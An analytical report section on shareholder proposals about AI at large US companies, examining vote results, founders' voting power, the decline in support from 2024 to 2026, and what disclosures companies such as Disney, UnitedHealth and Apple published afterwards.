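Apple's biggest American shareholders probably voted against the AFL-CIO's proposal. Lindsey Stewart, an analyst at Morningstar, said in ESG Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors* that Vanguard, BlackRock and Berkshire Hathaway were unlikely to have supported it. Together they held about a fifth of Apple, and Stewart estimated that close to a majority of the other shareholders could have been in favour. That estimate may be too low, because many shares were not voted. If the three firms voted all of their roughly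 3.2 billion shares against the proposal, it won about 58% of the remaining votes and would have passed without their opposition.

The AFL-CIO survey of 2025 votes covers 22 proposals that the federation favoured, including its own AI proposal at Lyft. Among the large managers, Vanguard voted for two of the 22, BlackRock for three and State Street for six. These totals do not show how any of the three voted at Lyft, but they make support from Vanguard or BlackRock unlikely.

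State Street also voted for all 22 proposals on behalf of its Taft-Hartley pension clients. The same manager can evidently vote very differently when a client wants it to, which helps explain why the AFL-CIO puts so much effort into pension trustees.

Westcott describes a wider retreat among asset managers in 2025, when they cut back their discussions with companies and removed or softened references to environmental and social goals in their voting guidelines. New SEC guidance made it riskier for a large shareholder to press a company on social or environmental policy, because an investor that seemed to be trying to influence control of the company could face heavier disclosure requirements. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were also defending an antitrust lawsuit by 11 states over their climate commitments.

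Norges Bank Investment Management was under less pressure from American politicians, but it did not support every AI proposal either. At Amazon in 2026, it voted against the proposal for a report on data centres because it saw no significant gaps in how the company managed or reported the risk. Glass Lewis had given much the same reason the year before, and Amazon would probably have to miss its climate goals more visibly before either changed its mind. Norges Bank also voted against the AFL-CIO's proposal for an independent chair at Amazon.

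### What the founders' votes hide

The published percentages at Meta and Alphabet understate support among ordinary shareholders because the founders have extra votes. A rough estimate of that support assumes that the founders opposed the proposal and that every share was voted. Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.8% of the votes at Meta, which leaves 39.2% for everyone else. The NLPC's 2026 proposal won 10.2% of all votes, so its support among the other shareholders was about 26% (10.2 ÷ 39.2). At Alphabet, where the founders hold 52.9% of the votes, a proposal that won 12.3% also had about 26% support among the other shareholders (12.3 ÷ 47.1).

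In practice, shareholders do not vote every share. If some shareholders other than the founders did not vote, the founders cast a larger share of the votes and the true figure is above 26%. It would be lower if the founders had voted in favour, but both boards opposed the proposal.

Excluding the founders' votes also narrows the gap between the 2026 data centre results. Support rises from 7.4% to about 16% at Alphabet and from 6.9% to about 18% at Meta, close to the 18.4% at Amazon, so shareholders at the three companies had fairly similar views.

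The opposite happens with the NLPC's proposals. Their raw results for 2025 were all close to 11%, but insiders at Meta and Alphabet hold shares with extra votes, and Apple and Amazon have no such shares. Support among outside shareholders was therefore more than twice as high at Meta and Alphabet than at the other two. Westcott found that Glass Lewis backed all four of the NLPC's proposals that year and ISS backed only two. If ISS backed the ones at Meta and Alphabet, as it did in 2026, its advice may explain part of the gap.

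### Why support fell

AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 21.4% support in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Both drops were probably smaller than they look.

Cavé and colleagues found only three AI proposals with more than 20% support in 2024, at Apple, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery. Glass Lewis's average of 21.4% at three other companies that year would require at least one more, so Glass Lewis must have included different proposals or calculated support differently.

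Support still fell in 2025. Westcott found that average support for a handful of AI governance proposals, across all companies, dropped from 19.1% to 9%. But Hong's ISS study, *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, concluded that AI proposals had mostly lost less support than other environmental and social proposals. Hong used a much broader definition, which included proposals that never mention AI if the company's strategy depends on AI.

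Part of the drop in Westcott's figures comes from a change in the mix of proposals. The AFL-CIO's general request for a report on AI had produced the best results of 2024, and in 2025 the federation asked Amazon and Lyft for something else. But the mix cannot explain the result at Amazon. The AFL-CIO's milder request there received only 10.3% of the vote, little more than its 2024 proposal for a new committee, and Glass Lewis opposed both. If shareholders had been as open to such requests as in 2024, the milder one should have done clearly better.

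Proxy advisers and asset managers both became less supportive of environmental and social proposals around this time, and the order of events suggests that the managers had more effect on the votes. Average support for these proposals, excluding those from conservative groups, fell from 39.5% in 2021 to 19.7% in 2024, when ISS still backed more than half of them. Average support fell only another five points, to 14.8%, in 2025, when ISS's support collapsed. Amazon's other proposals fit this pattern. GeekWire reported that support for a report on plastic packaging fell from 49% in 2022 to 13.5% in 2025, and that support for one on warehouse safety fell from 44% to 22%, even though Glass Lewis recommended voting for the warehouse proposal in 2025.

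Better disclosure by companies, the explanation boards would prefer, cannot explain much of the 2025 drop in support. Support also fell that year for proposals on climate, diversity and lobbying, and companies are unlikely to have improved their reporting on all of these subjects at once. Many were removing material on diversity and climate from their reports. Disclosure did feature in some decisions on AI proposals. Both advisers cited it when opposing Arjuna's proposal at Microsoft, and Glass Lewis and Norges Bank gave the same reason on Amazon's data centres.

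The second drop, from 9.8% to 7.6%, is mostly due to which proposals were put to a vote. Ten AI-related results that Glass Lewis and Westcott report for the three companies in 2026 average 7.6%, so Glass Lewis' figure is very probably based on them. One of the ten, a floor proposal for a workers' advisory council at Amazon, received 0.001%. Most shareholders vote before the meeting on a form that lists only the printed proposals, so almost nobody could have voted for it. Another, a conservative investor's proposal on Alphabet's water use, received 1.5%. The average is 8.4% without the Amazon proposal and 9.3% without either, which is close to the 2025 level.

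Support for repeated proposals followed the same pattern. Votes for the NLPC's proposals at Alphabet and Meta moved by less than half a percentage point from 2025 to 2026. Support for the data centre proposal slipped at Amazon but doubled from a low base at Meta. At Digital Realty, which owns data centres, support for NorthStar Asset Management's request for a report on water risks rose from 10.4% to 22.5%. Shareholders' views of AI proposals seem to have changed sharply between 2024 and 2025 and then settled.

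In December 2025, more than 26% of votes at Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, favoured a report on whether the company's human rights checks prevent customers from misusing its AI and cloud services. That is about as much support as the NLPC won from outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet, though conservative investors have not taken up the subject of the Microsoft proposal. Microsoft shareholders are due to vote on it again on December 8, 2026.

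## Whether the proposals changed what companies do

Because the votes are advisory, any effect the AI proposals had came from companies choosing to act. A company might publish more about its AI, give its directors new duties or change how it uses the technology. Other investors might expect more from companies. The evidence is strongest for disclosure, especially at three companies where filers withdrew their proposals in early 2024 in return for a promise.

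### What companies published after the withdrawals

The AFL-CIO said it dropped its proposals at Disney and Comcast because both companies agreed to disclose more about their use of AI (Hudson, 2024, *Shareholders Prod Big Tech, Entertainment Giants Over AI Risks*). SHARE withdrew a similar proposal at the health insurer UnitedHealth that March.

Disney's first disclosure on AI was three sentences in its *2023 SSI Report* (2024), a sustainability report published in June 2024. Disney promised to use AI responsibly and mentioned a process for identifying risks, with "appropriate updates" to the board, but did not say what it used AI for.

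A year later, Disney's *Artificial Intelligence* topic brief (2025) gave a fuller account. It describes a central review that a business unit must go through before it tests or introduces a new use of AI, even in research. Specialists in fields such as intellectual property, privacy and human rights look for risks and help plan how to reduce them. The executives who lead the review also update the board.

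The brief mentions everything the AFL-CIO had asked about, but it lists only three broad purposes for Disney's use of AI: supporting creative work, improving the guest experience and making operations more efficient. It names no AI system and doesn't give the number of proposed uses that the reviewers have changed or rejected. Disney's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) repeats the brief almost word for word and adds a promise to consider audiences' expectations.

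Comcast is harder to judge. PRI's *AI Transparency Report at Comcast Corp* lists the proposal as withdrawn but gives no reason, and the AFL-CIO's statement mentioned only more disclosure. Without knowing the terms, other shareholders cannot check whether Comcast kept its promise.

SHARE did publish the terms at UnitedHealth. The company agreed to report within the next quarter on its ethical guidelines for AI, its AI governance, the limits on its use of AI, and how people could complain or seek a review. UnitedHealth Group (2024) released its sustainability report on May 16, about on schedule. Cavé and colleagues found that it had a section on how the company used AI, who oversaw it and what principles applied, along with an independent assessment of the company's responsible AI programme. Their summary does not mention a complaints process, which would probably matter most to a patient refused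 coverage.

Much of this was not new. UnitedHealth Group's *2021 Sustainability Report* already had a section on responsible AI, with principles on fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy. The *2022 Sustainability Report* said that an internal board had reviewed all the models with the highest potential for harm and would review the rest in 2023. It also announced plans for an outside advisory board. SHARE's proposal may have prompted the company to say more, but it did not start the programme or the reporting on it.

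The three withdrawals therefore produced modest results. The AFL-CIO had not expected much more from an agreement. Brandon Rees told The Star in January 2024 that agreements with Apple and Disney would only bring the two companies into line with what others, such as Microsoft, already disclosed.

A withdrawal does not always mean the company has conceded anything. In 2025, religious investors withdrew a proposal at UnitedHealth about restrictions on access to care after the company had twice tried to exclude it. The investors told Healthcare Dive that they wanted to keep the chance to refile it the next year.

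### Apple, Netflix and Microsoft

At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, chief executive Tim Cook promised that the company would disclose more about its plans for generative AI later that year. SHARE attributes this promise to the 37.5% vote for the proposal. But Rathbones' *Apple*, an account by a British wealth manager that voted for the proposal, says that Cook made the promise at the same meeting as the vote. He was therefore not responding to months of pressure after the result, though Apple may have known that support was high because most votes arrive before the meeting.

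Apple also had a commercial reason to talk about generative AI, because its rivals had already released products. In June 2024 it announced its own AI features, called Apple Intelligence, and published four principles for developing them responsibly. The principles cover products for customers, not whether Apple uses AI to hire or manage its staff, which was a large part of what the AFL-CIO had asked.

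Netflix's 2025 guidance for production partners is closer to the federation's aims. It tells them not to use generative AI to replace performances or union-covered work without consent, which is more specific than anything in Disney's briefs. However, the guidance appeared more than a year after the vote, and the contracts that ended Hollywood's 2023 strikes already restricted how studios could use AI. Those contracts are the more likely cause, since a studio that breaks them faces a grievance or a strike.

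Microsoft promised an annual report in July 2023, when it and six other companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Arjuna's proposal won about 21% of the vote in December 2023, so the vote cannot have caused that promise, even though Microsoft published its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* afterward, in May 2024.

Governments have since given companies other reasons to disclose more. Makinde and Lee (2026), in *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, point to the European Union's AI Act and a voluntary G7 reporting framework that leading AI developers have pledged to use. A company preparing for either would have to write down much of what shareholders were requesting.

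### Board duties and conduct

Filers who asked directly for new board duties got little. Amazon did not create the AI committee that the AFL-CIO asked for in 2024. Alphabet's shareholders voted on proposals about the audit committee's duties in 2024 and again in 2026, so the company had evidently not satisfied the filers.

UnitedHealth's reports show a small sign of change. The 2022 report said that clinical, technology, privacy and legal leaders oversaw AI. The company's *Responsible business practices*, a summary of the following year's report, adds that this oversight structure "extends from the board of directors down". The directors may have taken on a new duty, or the company may have described an existing one for the first time.

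Evidence that a proposal changed a company's conduct is even scarcer. Makinde and Lee cite research by Öykü Işık and Ankita Goswami, of the business school IMD, which found that companies struggle to turn AI principles into practice because of gaps in accountability, resources and strategy. Disney's brief does make business leaders responsible for assessing each use and submitting it for review. To know whether the review works, shareholders would need results, such as how often it stopped a project. At UnitedHealth, they would need to know how often staff overrule a system that recommends denying care. In its talks with companies, SHARE had warned that performance targets can push employees to accept whatever the system recommends.

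Hong notes a wider concern that voluntary disclosure can become "marketing window dressing". A published policy still has some use, because employees, journalists and regulators can hold the company to it. In 2026, for example, the American Baptist Home Mission Societies tried to hold Amazon to the AI policies it had published.

At Meta, even a majority of outside shareholders could achieve little. Makinde and Lee report that Arjuna's 2024 proposal on false information won 53.6% of the independent vote, which excludes insiders' shares. Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes defeated it. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. That programme checked posts of all kinds, whereas Arjuna had asked about false information from generative AI, but the decision gives little sign that the vote had made Meta more cautious.

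### What other investors came to expect

The AFL-CIO's request spread to other filers. Cavé and colleagues count seven companies that received a request for a report on AI use and ethical guidelines in 2024. The AFL-CIO filed at five of them, and others filed at UnitedHealth and Paramount. The request in PRI's *AI Governance at UnitedHealth Group Incorporated* is for "a transparency report that explains the Company's use of Artificial Intelligence", nearly the same wording as the AFL-CIO's proposal at Comcast.

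Investors were already interested in AI without the AFL-CIO's prompting. The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, convened by the non-profit World Benchmarking Alliance, presses technology companies to adopt and publish AI principles. Its investors managed more than $8.5 trillion by February 2024, the month of the Apple vote, according to Hong.

The alliance's 2023 benchmark found that 44 of 200 digital technology companies, or 22%, disclosed the principles they followed when developing, deploying or buying AI. SHARE called this an improvement on earlier years. The figure is a useful baseline for the coalition's work, but it cannot measure the effect of the AFL-CIO's, which began with the 2024 proxy season. A later rise would show that investors had an effect only if the companies they contacted had improved faster than similar companies they did not contact.

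Votes for the proposals fell in 2025, which also makes it hard to argue that the proposals permanently raised investors' expectations. Filers learned from one another, but the largest American fund managers barely increased their support.

### Are union proposals bargaining tools?

Critics suspect that unions file proposals to gain leverage over wages and contracts. The AFL-CIO was open about its interest in labour issues. Its affiliates include the Writers Guild of America East and Actors' Equity, according to TVNewsCheck. The AFL-CIO announced the AI proposals in October 2023, while Hollywood's actors were on strike. Michael Forsythe, a store employee, presented the proposal at Apple's meeting, according to *Apple investors reject call for ethics transparency on company's AI use* (2024).

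Two academic studies, both from before the AFL-CIO's first AI proposals, offer some evidence for the suspicion that unions use shareholder proposals to bargain for better contracts. *Opportunistic Proposals by Union Shareholders* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and Yi, 2019) compared years in which a company's labour contract expired with other years. A proposal is worth more to a union when a contract is about to expire, because the union can offer to drop it in return for better terms. Unions filed more proposals in expiration years, particularly when negotiations were contentious, but other shareholders did not.

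In *Corporate Governance Objectives of Labor Union Shareholders*, Agrawal (2012) studied how funds tied to the AFL-CIO voted before and after 2005, when several large unions left the federation. The funds became less likely to oppose directors at companies whose workers the AFL-CIO no longer represented. Other institutional investors showed no similar change, which suggests that the funds had been voting partly with those workers in mind.

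The usual reply is that a union proposal wins votes only if other investors agree with it. A union may want bargaining power and still ask for a report that is useful to other investors. At Apple, those investors had their own reasons for wanting one. Rathbones worried that hiring software might favour applicants who resemble existing staff, and that AI might spread misinformation. According to PRI, the Italian fund manager Anima said that Apple's lack of disclosure made it harder for shareholders to evaluate the risks.

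This reply holds for Apple and Netflix but not for Disney or Comcast, where the AFL-CIO withdrew its proposals, so other shareholders never voted on them. A union that traded a proposal for something in bargaining would do so by withdrawing it. There is no sign of such a trade at either company, and any shareholder can read what Disney published. Still, the possibility is a good reason for filers to publish their terms, as SHARE did.

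### Voting against directors

The AFL-CIO tried a more forceful method in 2026 by opposing Amazon director Jonathan Rubinstein, though its list of key votes does not include a reason.

A vote against a director can have consequences that an advisory vote lacks. At UnitedHealth, for example, a director who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, and the board must accept unless it has a compelling reason to refuse. Campaigns against directors also don't depend on Rule 14a-8, so they would still be possible if the rule were abolished.

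Campaigns against directors are a poor way to ask for something specific, however. A director may lose votes over excluded proposals, executive pay or the share price, and the vote total does not show which. Many investors who would like a report on AI would think it excessive to remove a director for not publishing one. Barchart reported that Amazon's shareholders backed the board that May. At Meta, such a campaign would face the same obstacle as a proposal, since Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the board.

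### Companies without listed shares

*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) describes investors as one of several groups that can influence AI companies, alongside workers, governments and the media. The other groups matter more at developers whose shares the public cannot buy, because the AFL-CIO's index funds hold no stock in those companies and so cannot file proposals.

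Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. Under Rule 14a-8, someone who bought $25,000 of stock at the offering must hold it for a year before filing a proposal, so a proposal from such an investor could probably not reach the ballot until 2028. A shareholder with only $2,000 of stock could not file until November 2029. If the SEC has abolished the rule by then, state law and Anthropic's governing documents will determine whether shareholders can file.
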